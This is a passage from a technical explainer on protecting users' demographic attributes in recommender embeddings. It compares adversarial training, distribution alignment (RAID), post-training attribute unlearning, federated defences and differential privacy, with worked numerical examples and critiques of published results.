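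| 50 | 0 | 77.8% | 44.9% | 2.65% |
| 50 | 0.1 | 72.2% | 34.6% | 2.22% |
| 50 | 1 | 86.0% | 70.3% | 2.22% |
| *Always guessing the commonest answer* | | *71.7%* | *34.7%* | |

With ten numbers per embedding and λ at 0.1, accuracy in predicting both attributes falls to the majority baseline, and the recommender finds about 6% fewer of the withheld films. With 50 numbers and λ at 1, the defence makes both attributes much easier to predict than without it. Resheff and colleagues suspect that the learning rate was too high and training diverged.

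Marta and Idris show how this could happen. The classifier's loss has no upper limit, so moving an embedding further to the wrong side always raises it. If the step above were 40 times as large, Marta would land at (−4, 5) and Idris, who started at (1, 2), at about (7.9, −2.6). The old classifier would be wrong about both of them, but they would be much further apart than before, and a new classifier would only have to learn that the sides had swapped.

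The company might not notice from the quality of its recommendations that the defence had backfired. With 50 numbers, the recommender found 2.22% of the withheld films both when the defence worked and when it backfired. Feng and colleagues reported a similar failure on the music dataset Last.fm-360K. Adversarial training of a neural recommender raised the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender from 71.6% to 98.2%, while the hit rate at 10 fell only from 10.7% to 10.4%.

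### Attackers who train afterwards

The embeddings may contain the attribute even when the classifier used in training does no better than chance. That classifier has to learn while training keeps changing the embeddings to make it fail. A real attacker receives the finished embeddings and can study them for as long as necessary.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that a new classifier can partly recover an attribute that the classifier used in training no longer detects. They trained a network to predict from a tweet's text whether its emojis were positive or negative, while hiding whether the author wrote in African-American English, which they used as a proxy for race. Half the tweets were in each group, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The accuracy of the classifier used in training fell to 49.0%. They then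 froze the network and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. On tweets that had played no part in the training, it reached 59.7%. Without any defence, accuracy on the original tweets was 64.5%.

In another test, on a network that predicted whether a tweet mentioned another user, the defence reduced a new classifier's accuracy for gender only from 60.1% to 58.5%. Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the defence with larger classifiers, higher values of λ and several classifiers at once. Training against five classifiers lowered the accuracy for race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but the network could no longer learn its main task when trained against ten. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed the attribute completely.

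Resheff and colleagues, who include Elazar, replied by testing new classifiers, including support vector machines, random forests and gradient boosting, on their defended embeddings. None beat the majority baseline by more than 0.1 points for gender, and none beat it for age. They conclude that the method works well, at least for recommenders, but concede that it has no provable guarantee and advise companies to run a similar check.

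This reply is weaker than it looks because the range of classifiers was tested only on embeddings trained with λ at 1, where the recommender found a fifth fewer withheld films than without a defence. For the more attractive setting, with λ at 0.1, Resheff and colleagues report results only for a classifier of the kind used in training. Accuracy is also an insensitive measure here, since under the same bell-curve assumption as before, an attack with a balanced accuracy of 60% would beat the majority baseline by only about 0.3 points.

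*Privacy-Aware Recommendation with Private-Attribute Protection using Adversarial Learning* (Beigi, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2019) introduces RAP, a recommender designed to protect users against an attacker who sees the films they have rated and those the system recommends to them. RAP is trained against a network that predicts a user's gender, age and occupation from the embeddings of all these films and of the user. The researchers tested it on MovieLens 100K by removing 35 ratings from each test user's history and adding 35 recommendations. The defence lowered a separate attacker's AUC from 0.77 to 0.60 for gender, from 0.71 to 0.54 for age and from 0.83 to 0.73 for occupation. The share of recommendations that matched the removed films barely changed, from 15.6% to 15.2%.

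However, this attacker was trained on other users' original histories, not on defended recommendations. One trained on defended lists might do better. The AUC without the defence is identical to four decimal places whether the experiment replaced 35, 40 or 45 films, so it may come from complete histories. If so, part of the improvement comes from removing ratings, not from the defence. Beigi and colleagues didn't attack the user embeddings on their own, so their results give little evidence of what a curious partner could infer.

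Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022) answered the objection more directly in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*. Their system, Adv-MultVAE, adds gradient reversal to an autoencoder. After training, they froze the model and trained a new attacker on the embeddings. On MovieLens 1M, the attacker's balanced accuracy for gender was 57.2%, down from 70.7% without the defence. On a music dataset drawn from LFM-2B, it was 60.9%, down from 71.7%. The defence removed about two thirds of the attacker's advantage over blind guessing on MovieLens and about half on the music dataset. New attackers consistently did better than the classifier used in training, as Elazar and Goldberg had found with text.

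An autoencoder has an advantage over matrix factorization here because one shared network computes every user's embedding, so a change that hides one user's gender can also help hide another's. The results above come from Ganhör and colleagues' tests on users the model hadn't trained on.

The defence lowered NDCG at 10 from 0.621 to 0.593 on MovieLens. But an undefended model trained for as long scored 0.591, so the loss seems to come from overfitting. Ganhör and colleagues chose the version of the model on which the training classifier did worst, which usually came late in training, after recommendations had started to get worse. A company could instead test each version with a new attacker, which would also better measure how much each one leaks.

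### Hiding several attributes at once

A model that hides gender may still reveal age. *Simultaneous Unlearning of Multiple Protected User Attributes From Variational Autoencoder Recommenders* (Escobedo, Ganhör and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several attributes by giving each its own classifier and its own λ. Its system, AdvXMultVAE, treats age as a number, so the age classifier's loss is its squared error. The table shows how well new attackers did on MovieLens 1M, with age errors converted into years.

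| Attributes hidden | Gender, balanced accuracy | Age, average error | NDCG at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | 8.7 years | 0.627 |
| Gender | 59.1% | 8.7 years | 0.612 |
| Age | 69.3% | 10.3 years | 0.625 |
| Both, settings best for gender | 57.1% | 10.1 years | 0.612 |
| Both, settings best for age | 59.0% | 10.3 years | 0.611 |

Hiding one attribute does almost nothing to hide the other. Results for RAP were similar. The AUC for age was 0.68 when RAP was trained against gender alone and 0.54 when it was trained against all three attributes. A company therefore has to decide in advance which attributes a recipient might want to infer. *LEGO* (2025) criticises AdvXMultVAE for adapting inefficiently when the list of attributes changes.

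The defence hides age well. Ages in MovieLens have a standard deviation of 12.9 years, so if they followed a bell curve, always guessing the average would be off by about 10.3 years. On music data, the error in guessing age rose only from about 5.1 to 5.3 years. Escobedo and colleagues attribute this partly to a weaker link between listeners' tastes and their stated ages.

Hiding both attributes appears to protect gender slightly better than hiding gender alone, but the results varied by more than five points between test groups, so a two-point difference is weak evidence. Increasing λ for gender made gender harder to predict up to a point, but at the highest values tested it became easier to predict again.

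### Aligning groups without an opponent

RAID, the defence that Feng and colleagues propose, doesn't use a simulated attacker. It tries to give women's and men's embeddings the same distribution, so that there is no difference for any classifier to learn. It works as follows:

1. Train the recommender normally for a few rounds, so that the embeddings reflect people's tastes.
2. Group the users by the attribute, for example into women and men. Each group's embeddings form a cloud of points.
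3. Calculate a common centre, which is another cloud that lies between the groups.
4. Continue training, but add a penalty for the distance between each group's cloud and the centre. Recalculate the centre every few rounds.

RAID measures these distances with the Wasserstein distance, which is based on the least movement needed to turn one cloud into another. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with half the women at 1 and half at 3, and half the men at 5 and half at 7. RAID squares the distance each point moves. Moving 1 to 5 and 3 to 7 gives the smallest possible average, 16, so the Wasserstein distance is the square root of 16, which is 4. Moving 1 to 7 and 3 to 5 would give an average of 20.

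The centre is the cloud with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to the groups. Larger groups get more weight, so fewer people's embeddings have to move far. Suppose 30% of users are women, with embeddings at 1 and 3, and 70% are men, with embeddings at 5 and 7. The centre then has points at 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 5 = 3.8 and 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 7 = 5.8, so the women move by 2.8 and the men by 1.2. Differences within each group remain. For example, the women who started at 1 are still below those who started at 3.

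A second term keeps the centre from becoming too compact. If everyone moved to 5, no one could infer gender, but the recommender couldn't tell people's tastes apart either. The complete loss is

L_rec + η Σᵢ W²(group i, centre)

where W is the Wasserstein distance and η sets the weight of the defence. While the embeddings move, the centre stays fixed, so training doesn't have to balance two networks that keep reacting to each other. Feng and colleagues found this faster and more stable than adversarial training.

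### Comparing the defences

Feng and colleagues compared RAID with adversarial training and with adding noise to the embeddings. The table shows the attacker's balanced accuracy in inferring gender on MovieLens 1M, with the recommender's hit rate at 10 in brackets.

| Defence | Matrix factorization | Neural | Graph-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% (10.4%) | 74.9% (10.6%) | 70.2% (10.0%) |
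| Noise | 44.3% (4.9%) | 73.4% (1.5%) | 42.9% (4.2%) |
| Adversarial training | 61.1% (9.7%) | 51.8% (9.8%) | 59.8% (8.3%) |
| RAID | 50.0% (8.9%) | 50.0% (9.8%) | 50.0% (8.5%) |

Adding noise works worst overall. For the neural recommender, it ruins the recommendations and still leaves gender almost as easy to infer as before. RAID reduces the attack to blind guessing for all three recommenders and lowers the hit rate by 8–15%. Adversarial training lowers the hit rate by about the same amount on average, but the attack still does substantially better than blind guessing on two of the three.

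Attack accuracies below 50% with noise don't show better protection than RAID's 50%. Elazar and Goldberg point out that with two equally common classes, accuracy below 50% is as informative as accuracy above it. If an attack is reliably right only 43% of the time, the attacker can reverse every answer and be right 57% of the time. A partner would notice this by testing the classifier on some labelled users.

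F1 is even easier to misread. RAID's F1 for gender was 0.267 for all three recommenders, which an attacker could produce by giving everyone the same answer, even though it looks far below chance. Suppose a test group has equal numbers of women and men and the score is the F1 for women. Always answering "woman" has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, so F1 is 0.667. Always answering "man" finds no women, so F1 is 0. If the attacker always answers "woman" in two of five test rounds and "man" in the other three, the average F1 is 0.267, although balanced accuracy is 50% in every round. Feng and colleagues describe their F1 as micro-averaged, meaning that they pool all the answers, but a pooled F1 would equal accuracy and so would be 0.5 for this attacker. The difference between an F1 of 0.267 and one of 0.5 may therefore not reflect how well a defence works.

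An attacker that gives the same answer for every user may also have failed to learn from information in the embeddings. The attacker's network in these tests had a strong penalty on large weights, which makes small differences between embeddings hard to use. A partner could avoid this problem by rescaling the embeddings first.

Other attacks on RAID's MovieLens embeddings suggest that a little information about gender remains. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, reached a balanced accuracy of 53.5%. In a separate test, the neural attacker scored 50.0% with a fifth of the users labelled and 53.3% with four fifths. A support vector machine scored 41% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 43%. Reversing their answers would give 59% and 57%, if the pattern held for new users.

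RAID also failed to hide gender in the graph-based recommender on Last.fm-360K, where the attacker's balanced accuracy fell only from 73.1% to 64.4%. The hit rate didn't change, so a higher η might have hidden gender better while making the recommendations somewhat worse. RAID lowered the attacker's balanced accuracy to about 50% for matrix factorization and the neural recommender on the same data, with almost no loss in hit rate.

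### What the guarantee covers

Feng and colleagues say that RAID has a theoretical guarantee, unlike earlier defences. The principle is sound. If women's and men's embeddings have exactly the same distribution, no attacker, however powerful, can use an embedding to infer its owner's gender better than by guessing without it. Adversarial training, by contrast, shows only that one particular classifier failed to infer it.

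But RAID doesn't guarantee that the distributions will be the same. The mathematical result that Feng and colleagues cite implies that a centre calculated from a sample of users becomes as good as the true one as the sample grows to infinity, provided the users are independent random draws. It doesn't show that the embeddings reach the centre, and the recommender's loss keeps moving them away from it.

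Bringing the clouds close together isn't enough either. The highest balanced accuracy that any attacker can achieve is

1 − overlap/2

where the overlap is the share of the two distributions that coincides. It is 1 if they are identical, which gives 50%, and 0 if they have nothing in common, which gives 100%. Suppose training ends with women at 3.80 and 5.80 and men at 3.81 and 5.81. The Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, but the overlap is zero, and a partner who receives the exact numbers can identify everyone's gender.

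Even perfect alignment can leak the attribute when the number of users is finite. If RAID moves exactly one woman and one man to each point of the centre, a partner who knows that one of the two people at 3.8 is a man can conclude that the other is a woman. In less extreme cases, a woman's nearest neighbours would include slightly more men than expected by chance. This may be why the nearest-neighbour attack on RAID scored below 50%.

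The guarantee also doesn't cover people whose attributes the company doesn't know. RAID can only align users it can assign to a group, and Feng and colleagues removed everyone without valid attribute data before they began. Where stating a gender is optional, the people who leave the field blank may be those who most want to keep it private. If each user has a separate embedding, as in matrix factorization, RAID doesn't move theirs towards the centre. A bookshop that knows the gender of some of these people could still use the usual attack to infer it for the rest. To protect them, the film service would have to ask for or infer the very information it wants to hide.

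Finally, the guarantee assumes that the attacker has only the embedding. Suppose young women and older men tend to like romances, while young men and older women tend to prefer thrillers. Taste might then be unrelated to gender across all ages, and the two clouds would already match. But if a bookshop knows that a customer is 25 and the customer's embedding indicates a taste for romances, it can infer that the customer is probably a woman.

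## Erasing an attribute after training, and in federated systems

RAID and adversarial training hide an attribute during training. A company whose recommender is already running can instead try to remove the attribute from the trained user embeddings. Researchers call both approaches attribute unlearning, by analogy with machine unlearning, which removes the effect of particular training records from a model.

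### Why deletion is not enough

If Joan asks the film service to forget her ratings, it can delete them and retrain the recommender on everyone else's. The retrained model is what the service would have had if she had never signed up, so researchers use it as the standard for judging faster methods.

No such standard exists for gender. The film service never gave the recommender anyone's gender, so there is no gender record to delete, and retraining on the same ratings would produce embeddings that leak it again. Deleting Joan's ratings would remove her embedding, but she would also lose her recommendations, and other users' embeddings would still reveal their gender. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines attribute unlearning as successful if attackers can no longer predict the attribute. The result then depends on which attackers the researchers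 try.

*Making Users Indistinguishable* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents a way to edit trained embeddings without using the ratings, which helps when a company has discarded its training data or regulations restrict access to it. Editing also leaves the training process unchanged and is much faster. On MovieLens 1M, it took 29 seconds for a neural recommender, compared with 629 seconds for retraining with a similar penalty and 929 seconds for adversarial training.

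### Groups or individuals

The method adjusts the user embeddings to minimise

L = ℓᵤ + α ℓᵣ

Here ℓᵤ measures how easy it is to tell the attribute groups apart, ℓᵣ is the total squared distance between the edited embeddings and the originals, and α sets the balance between the two. Li and colleagues tried two versions of ℓᵤ.

The user-level version adds up the squared distances between every woman and every man. In the one-number example used for RAID, with women at 1 and 3 and men at 5 and 7, the average squared distance is (16 + 36 + 4 + 16)/4 = 18. If the edit left each group with one user at 3 and one at 5, nobody could infer gender from an embedding, but the average would still be 2. The average reaches zero only when everyone has the same embedding, which would ruin the recommendations.

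The distribution-level version uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the groups as wholes. It starts from a similarity score that is 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones, such as e^(−(x − y)²/8). Then

MMD² = (average similarity of two women) + (average similarity of two men) − 2 × (average similarity of a woman and a man)

In the example, this is 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.22 = 1.16. If both groups are at 3 and 5, all three averages are 0.80 and MMD is zero, although people within each group still differ.

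The table shows how well two attackers inferred gender from a neural recommender's embeddings on MovieLens 1M. Li and colleagues label these scores AUC, but their precision and recall figures show that the scores are balanced accuracies.

| Embeddings | Neural attacker | XGBoost | NDCG at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.6% | 72.7% | 0.505 |
| Edited, user-level loss | 50.0% | 98.5% | 0.443 |
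| Edited, distribution-level loss | 50.2% | 50.4% | 0.503 |
| Retrained with distribution-level loss | 50.3% | 52.6% | 0.496 |
| Adversarial training | 51.3% | 61.1% | 0.488 |

The user-level loss defeated the neural attacker but made gender almost perfectly predictable for XGBoost. It pulls every woman towards the men's average and every man towards the women's. If they all moved all the way in one step, the women in the example would land at 6 and the men at 2. Li and colleagues found that the real embeddings had collapsed into two narrow spikes. A decision tree can separate two spikes with a single cut, however close together they are, whereas a neural network may miss a tiny gap. XGBoost predicted gender accurately for people it hadn't trained on, so the difference between the groups was real, although Li and colleagues attribute its success to overfitting.

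With the distribution-level loss, both attacks did no better than guessing, and the recommendations barely changed. But the published scores for the original embeddings and for this loss are consistent with a test group of only 171 people, so they could easily be off by several points.

### More than two groups

*Post-Training Attribute Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares each group with a single anchor distribution, a random sample of all users' embeddings. With eight countries, this takes eight comparisons, while comparing every pair of groups takes 28. If 30% of users are women with embeddings at 1 and 3 and the rest are men with embeddings at 5 and 7, the anchor contains all four points, whereas RAID's centre has two new points between the groups.

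Chen and colleagues also replace ℓᵣ, because a small change to an embedding can alter the ranking more than a large one. Joan's embedding is (2, 0.5), and her list ranks thriller first, then comedy, then romance. Doubling the embedding to (4, 1) moves it a squared distance of 4.25 but leaves the order unchanged. The list reverses if the embedding moves to (1.2, 1.3), a squared distance of only 1.28.

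Chen and colleagues' penalty therefore protects each user's original top 20 recommendations. It applies when one of those items no longer scores clearly above the next one on the list, or above a randomly chosen item from outside the list. Calculating it requires the item embeddings but still no ratings. When they added random noise to embeddings 300 times, the penalty had a correlation of −0.77 with the similarity between the old and new lists, compared with −0.26 for squared distance.

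These are the balanced accuracies of a neural attacker against a neural recommender, with the hit rate at 10 in brackets:

| Attribute | Blind guessing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, MovieLens 1M | 50% | 76.0% (11.2%) | 50.4% (11.0%) |
| Three age groups, MovieLens 1M | 33.3% | 60.6% (11.2%) | 33.3% (10.9%) |
| Gender, LFM-2B | 50% | 69.1% (2.6%) | 50.7% (2.6%) |
| Eight countries, LFM-2B | 12.5% | 42.6% (2.6%) | 12.5% (2.3%) |

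For age, the attacker's pooled F1 after the edit was 0.567, about the share of users under 35, so it probably labeled everyone as under 35. Decision trees and XGBoost, which don't depend on the scale of their inputs, also scored about 33%, which makes it less likely that the attacker had just failed to learn. For gender, a support vector machine scored 46.4%. Reversing its answers would give 53.6%, so a small leak may remain.

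Chen and colleagues erase the attribute for all users at once. They leave for future work the case where only some users ask for erasure.

### Several attributes and changing requests

A company that has hidden gender may later need to hide age or occupation too. *LEGO* (2025) handles such requests in two steps. First, it makes a separate edited copy of all the embeddings for each attribute. Then it mixes the copies:

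U* = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + …

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Suppose Joan's embedding is (1.6, 0.9) in the copy without gender and (2.0, 0.1) in the copy without occupation. With equal weights, the company would share (1.8, 0.5). If it later has to hide age as well, it makes one more copy and recalculates the weights, without retraining the recommender or repeating the earlier edits.

Both steps minimise an estimate of the mutual information between the embeddings and the attributes. A neural network learns to estimate the probability of each label for a given embedding. The method then compares the probabilities the network gives to people's own labels with those it gives to other people's labels. If the embeddings reveal nothing about the attributes, people's own labels get no higher probabilities on average. In the first step, LEGO also limits how far each copy can move from the original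 embeddings.

Mixing can bring an attribute back, because the copy without occupation still contains gender. *LEGO* reports these balanced accuracies for a graph-based recommender on MovieLens 1M:

| Attributes erased | Gender (guessing: 50%) | 21 occupations (guessing: 4.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 11.4% |
| Gender | 51.2% | 9.4% |
| Occupation | 70.7% | 4.7% |
| Both | 55.1% | 5.8% |

Erasing all three attributes was less successful. Averaged over gender, age and occupation, the attacker's balanced accuracy on MovieLens 1M fell from 48–51% to 39–42%, depending on the recommender. Blind guessing would average about 29%, so roughly half of the attacker's advantage remained. On the smaller MovieLens 100K, accuracy after erasure was closer to guessing, at 28–32%. The hit rate hardly changed, falling from 9.1% to 8.8% in the worst case.

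The theorem in *LEGO* limits how much more the mixture can leak than embeddings edited for all the attributes together. *LEGO* presents this as a guarantee that the mixture protects every attribute, but the jointly edited embeddings may leak too. The theorem also assumes that leakage changes gradually as embeddings move. This can fail, as in the example of women at 3.80 and men at 3.81, where a shift of 0.01 is enough to reveal everyone's gender.

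### When the data stays on users' devices

Aligning groups requires one party to hold many people's embeddings and attributes. In a federated system, an organisation with many customers can do this, but a phone holds only its owner's data. *Aegis* (Wu, Jiang and Hu, 2025) brings post-training unlearning to federated recommenders. According to *FedAU2*, the *Aegis* method relies on data from groups of users, so it doesn't work when each participant is a single person.

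FedAU2 is designed for that case, although it hides attributes during training rather than afterwards. Each phone keeps its owner's ratings, user embedding and gender label on the device. The phone receives the shared recommender and a shared gender classifier from the server, trains both with gradient reversal, and sends back updates for the server to combine.

Adversarial training is often unstable, and few phones take part in any one round. FedAU2 therefore changes a user's embedding to mislead the classifier only while the classifier predicts that user's gender correctly. If the classifier gave Marta a 75% probability of being a woman, FedAU2 would change her embedding until the probability fell below 50%. This should also help prevent the runaway movement that made some adversarially trained embeddings leak more than undefended ones.

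However, the classifier's own update can reveal the label that the defence is meant to hide. For the logistic regression used earlier, the gradient for the constant b is the predicted probability of "woman" minus the true label (1 for a woman, 0 for a man). Marta's phone would send 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, and Idris's would send 0.29 − 0 = 0.29. The server could infer each person's gender from the sign of this number.

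To prevent this, FedAU2 multiplies the inputs to the classifier's last layer by random numbers centred on 1, some of them negative, and adds further noise. On MovieLens 1M with equal numbers of women and men, a server that attacked an autoencoder's updates inferred gender with up to 90% accuracy when the classifier was ordinary, and 58% when its last layer was randomised.

That test used one stored update per person. With 400 rounds and a tenth of the users in each, a phone would send about 40 updates. If each guess were right 58% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote over 40 guesses would be right about 85% of the time. The errors may well be correlated, but the experiment doesn't rule out an attack that combines a phone's updates.

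A second attacker tried to infer gender from the user embeddings, with a fifth of the users labelled. The table compares FedAU2 with the noise-based defence from Zhang and colleagues, again with the hit rate at 10 in brackets:

| Federated recommender | No defence | Noise | FedAU2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 70.3% (66.6%) | 61.8% (55.3%) | 51.4% (62.3%) |
| Autoencoder | 72.0% (69.0%) | 66.7% (53.7%) | 55.4% (67.0%) |
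| FedRAP | 70.9% (43.7%) | 66.2% (41.1%) | 62.8% (44.3%) |

FedAU2 protects gender better and preserves more recommendation quality. It works least well on FedRAP, which gives each user a personal adjustment to every item embedding instead of one short list of numbers.

### The company needs the labels

Like RAID, the methods for editing finished embeddings don't protect people such as Joan, whose gender the company doesn't know. A rule learned from labelled users and applied to everyone might protect her without a label, but LEGO and the methods of Li and colleagues and Chen and colleagues adjust each person's embedding separately.

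FedAU2 reduces the problem because the label stays on the phone. Joan might be willing to enter something on her phone that she wouldn't tell the film service, provided the updates don't reveal it. But if she leaves the field blank there too, the phone has no label with which to train her embedding against the classifier.

### Copies already shared

Issuing new embeddings doesn't change the old ones. If the bookshop kept last year's file, it can still run its gender classifier on that file, and the genders it inferred last year are usually still correct. Erasure protects customers who weren't in the old file, or all customers if the company does it before the first transfer.

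A recipient with both versions may learn more than it could from the old one alone. In the one-number example, moving both groups to 3 and 5 raises every woman's embedding by 2 and lowers every man's by 2. The new version alone reveals nothing about gender, but subtracting the old version from it reveals everyone's gender. Real edits are less uniform, but they still depend on each person's true label. When the edit begins, the MMD term pushes a woman and a man with identical embeddings in opposite directions. The difference between versions could therefore expose people whom the original attack would have misclassified.

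Li and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and *LEGO* test attackers only on the edited embeddings, not on the original and edited embeddings together. The closest evidence comes from *DRAUN*, which shows that when a federated system deletes training data on request, a malicious server can use the updates sent during unlearning to reconstruct that data.

LEGO's ability to handle changing requests creates a similar problem. Suppose the film service first shares the copy without gender, in which Joan is (1.6, 0.9). Later it also has to hide occupation, so it shares the equal mixture, in which she is (1.8, 0.5). The bookshop can double the second embedding and subtract the first to get (2.0, 0.1), her embedding in the copy without occupation. The service never shared that copy, and in the MovieLens experiment an attacker could infer gender from such a copy almost as well as from the original embeddings.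 The bookshop doesn't need to know the weights, because a classifier trained on both releases can learn the right combination from labelled users.

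## Adding noise and what differential privacy guarantees

With the defences in the last two sections, a company usually has to know a user's gender to hide it, and researchers can test these defences only against attackers they think of. Random noise avoids both problems in principle. A company can add it to Joan's data without knowing anything about her, and differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee about noisy outputs, then limits every possible attacker. The strength of the guarantee depends on a number called epsilon (ε), and what the guarantee means depends on where the company adds the noise.

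### What epsilon measures

Suppose the film service wants to know how many customers have watched a film about addiction. Each customer's phone gives the true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer 27% of the time. A "yes" from Joan's phone is only 2.7 times as likely if she has watched the film as if she hasn't. The service can still estimate the total, because it knows how often the phones give the wrong answer. If 36% of 10,000 phones answer "yes", about 20% of the customers have watched the film.

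This procedure is differentially private with ε = 1. In the general definition, which Zhang and colleagues give in the paper on their recommender GERAI, a randomised procedure f satisfies ε-differential privacy if

Pr[f(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[f(D′) ∈ O]

for every set of outputs O and any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. In the example the record is one answer, and the ratio 0.73/0.27 is e¹. At ε = 0 the output can't depend on the record at all. Some systems use a looser version that adds a small number δ to the right-hand side.

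To protect a number instead of a yes-or-no answer, a company can add noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The scale of the noise is the most that one record can change the number, divided by ε. One customer changes the count of a film's raters by at most 1, so at ε = 1 the scale is 1 and the average error is also 1. An error of that size hardly matters for a film with a thousand raters, but for an obscure film with two, it makes it hard to tell whether Joan is one of them.

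### One rating or a whole person

The definition protects one "record", which may be a single rating or everything a person has ever rated. If a company guarantees ε = 0.1 for each rating, any output is at most 1.105 times as likely with one of Joan's ratings as without it. If Joan has 100 ratings, that factor can apply once for each, so the guarantee for all her ratings together can weaken to ε = 10, a factor of about 22,000. For the average MovieLens 1M user, who has 166 ratings, the same calculation gives ε = 16.6.

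These totals are worst cases, and the real leak may be much smaller. But an ε for single ratings gives only a weak bound on how well an attacker can tell that Joan is a customer, or on what her ratings together reveal about her. A company that advertises a low ε without saying what it covers has not fully stated its guarantee.

### A limit on membership inference

When the guarantee covers a whole person, it directly limits user-level membership inference. Let O be all the outputs that lead an attacker to declare Joan a member. The chance of such an output is the true-positive rate (TPR) if she was in the training data and the false-positive rate (FPR) if she wasn't. The definition therefore gives

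TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

Applying it to the outputs that lead the attacker to declare her a non-member gives a second limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR)

The attacker has to obey both. These are the highest possible true-positive rates when the false-positive rate is 1%:

| ε for a whole person | Most members any attack can find |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

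Differential privacy gives a strong guarantee at ε = 1 and almost none at ε = 8. The strongest membership attack on the smaller MovieLens dataset found 68.9% of members at this false-positive rate, and ruling out an attack that good requires an ε below about 4.2. A higher ε may still be safe in practice, but a company has to show this with experiments, as it would without differential privacy.

If ε covers only one rating, the same table limits interaction-level membership inference instead.

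### Noise in a central model

In central differential privacy, the film service trains on everyone's true ratings and adds noise during training or before it publishes the result. Users have to trust the service, but not the people who see the result. This works well for results that depend on many people, such as the embedding of a popular film.

Central differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from learning patterns in the population. Suppose the published model shows that women on the service tend to prefer thrillers to romances. The model would show this whether or not Joan had signed up, so the guarantee allows it. Anyone who later sees that Joan likes thrillers can use the pattern to guess her gender. Jayaraman and Evans distinguish such imputation from leakage about a particular record, and differential privacy limits only the leakage.

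Central differential privacy is also a poor fit for a file of user embeddings. A guarantee covering all of a person's data would require Joan's row to look much the same whatever she had rated, which would make it useless for recommending books to her.

### Noise in everyone else's results

Joint differential privacy relaxes the guarantee to suit personalised systems. Joan's own recommendations may depend on her data to any degree, but everyone else's recommendations, taken together, must hardly change if her data change. Even if all the other customers pooled their recommendations, they could learn little about her.

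Matrix factorization can achieve this by adding noise to the item embeddings, then computing each user's embedding from the noisy item embeddings and that user's exact ratings. If the noise happens to be small, the thriller and romance keep embeddings close to (2, 0) and (0, 2), and Joan's ratings still give her an embedding close to (2, 0.5). That does no harm while the embedding stays on her phone. But joint privacy protects Joan only from other users, not from a recipient of her embedding. If the film service sends it to the bookshop, the bookshop's classifier still gives her an 82% probability of being a woman.

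DPMF, a private matrix factorization method from 2015, makes the item embeddings differentially private. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ordinary matrix factorization on MovieLens 100K. The hit rate at 5 fell from 34.8% to 19.5%, while an attacker's F1 for gender fell only from 0.81 to 0.78. DPNE, a newer method also based on matrix factorization, had a hit rate of 30.1%, but the attacker's F1 was still 0.79. Zhang and colleagues don't report ε for either method. Neither method protected gender well, which is unsurprising because both aim to hide individual records and the attacker could see each person's history.

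### Noise in the embedding itself

Local differential privacy adds noise to each person's data before anyone else receives it. The definition compares two people instead of two datasets, so Joan's data must be at most e^ε times as likely to produce any given noisy embedding as Idris's data, or anyone else's.

If this holds for every pair of people, it also holds on average for women and men. A man is at most e^ε times as likely as a woman to produce any given noisy embedding that the bookshop receives, and vice versa. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the user is a man after seeing the embedding are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of these two probabilities.

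On MovieLens 1M, 71.7% of users are men, so the initial odds that a user is male are 0.717/0.283 = 2.53. At ε = 1, the embedding can multiply or divide these odds by at most e ≈ 2.72, so they stay between 0.93 and 6.89, or probabilities of 48% and 87%. The table gives the same calculation for other values of ε, along with the highest balanced accuracy any attack could reach, e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

| ε | Probability that the user is male | Highest balanced accuracy |
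|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70–74% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 48–87% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 25–95% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 1.7–99.7% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 0.1–99.99% | 99.97% |

Unlike RAID or attribute unlearning, this guarantee protects Joan even though she never stated her gender. It covers every attribute at once, and the bookshop can't get around it with any amount of computing. If the bookshop has already guessed her gender from her first name, the guarantee limits how much her embedding can change the odds it started with.

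An ε of 1 still allows an attack to infer gender with a balanced accuracy of up to 73.1%, close to the 74.9% reached on undefended MovieLens embeddings. A real attack on embeddings with this much noise would probably do far worse, because the noise has to hide much more than gender. But to guarantee that gender inference stays close to guessing, a company would need an ε of about 0.1.

The guarantee limits what the bookshop can learn about Joan's taste just as tightly. If half of all customers like romances, an embedding with ε = 1 can raise the probability that Joan likes them from 50% to at most 73%. Suppose the film service clips both numbers in each embedding to between 0 and 2, because noise can't hide differences of unlimited size. Replacing one person with another can then change the two numbers by up to 4 in total, so ε = 1 requires noise with a scale of 4. The average error in each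 number is then twice the width of its range. With 32 numbers per embedding, the average error would be 32 times the width.

Averaging over many people removes most of this noise. The mean of 10,000 noisy embeddings would have a typical error of about 0.06 in each of the two numbers. Local privacy is therefore practical for learning about a population, but a partner recommending books to Joan needs accurate information about her.

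### What repeated releases add up to

Each new release weakens the guarantee. If the film service adds fresh noise to Joan's embedding every month and sends the result to the bookshop with ε = 1 each time, the total after five months is ε = 5. The range of possible probabilities that she is male widens from 48–87% after the first release to 1.7–99.7% after the fifth. If her true embedding doesn't change, the bookshop could average 100 copies to reduce the typical noise to a tenth of that in a single copy.

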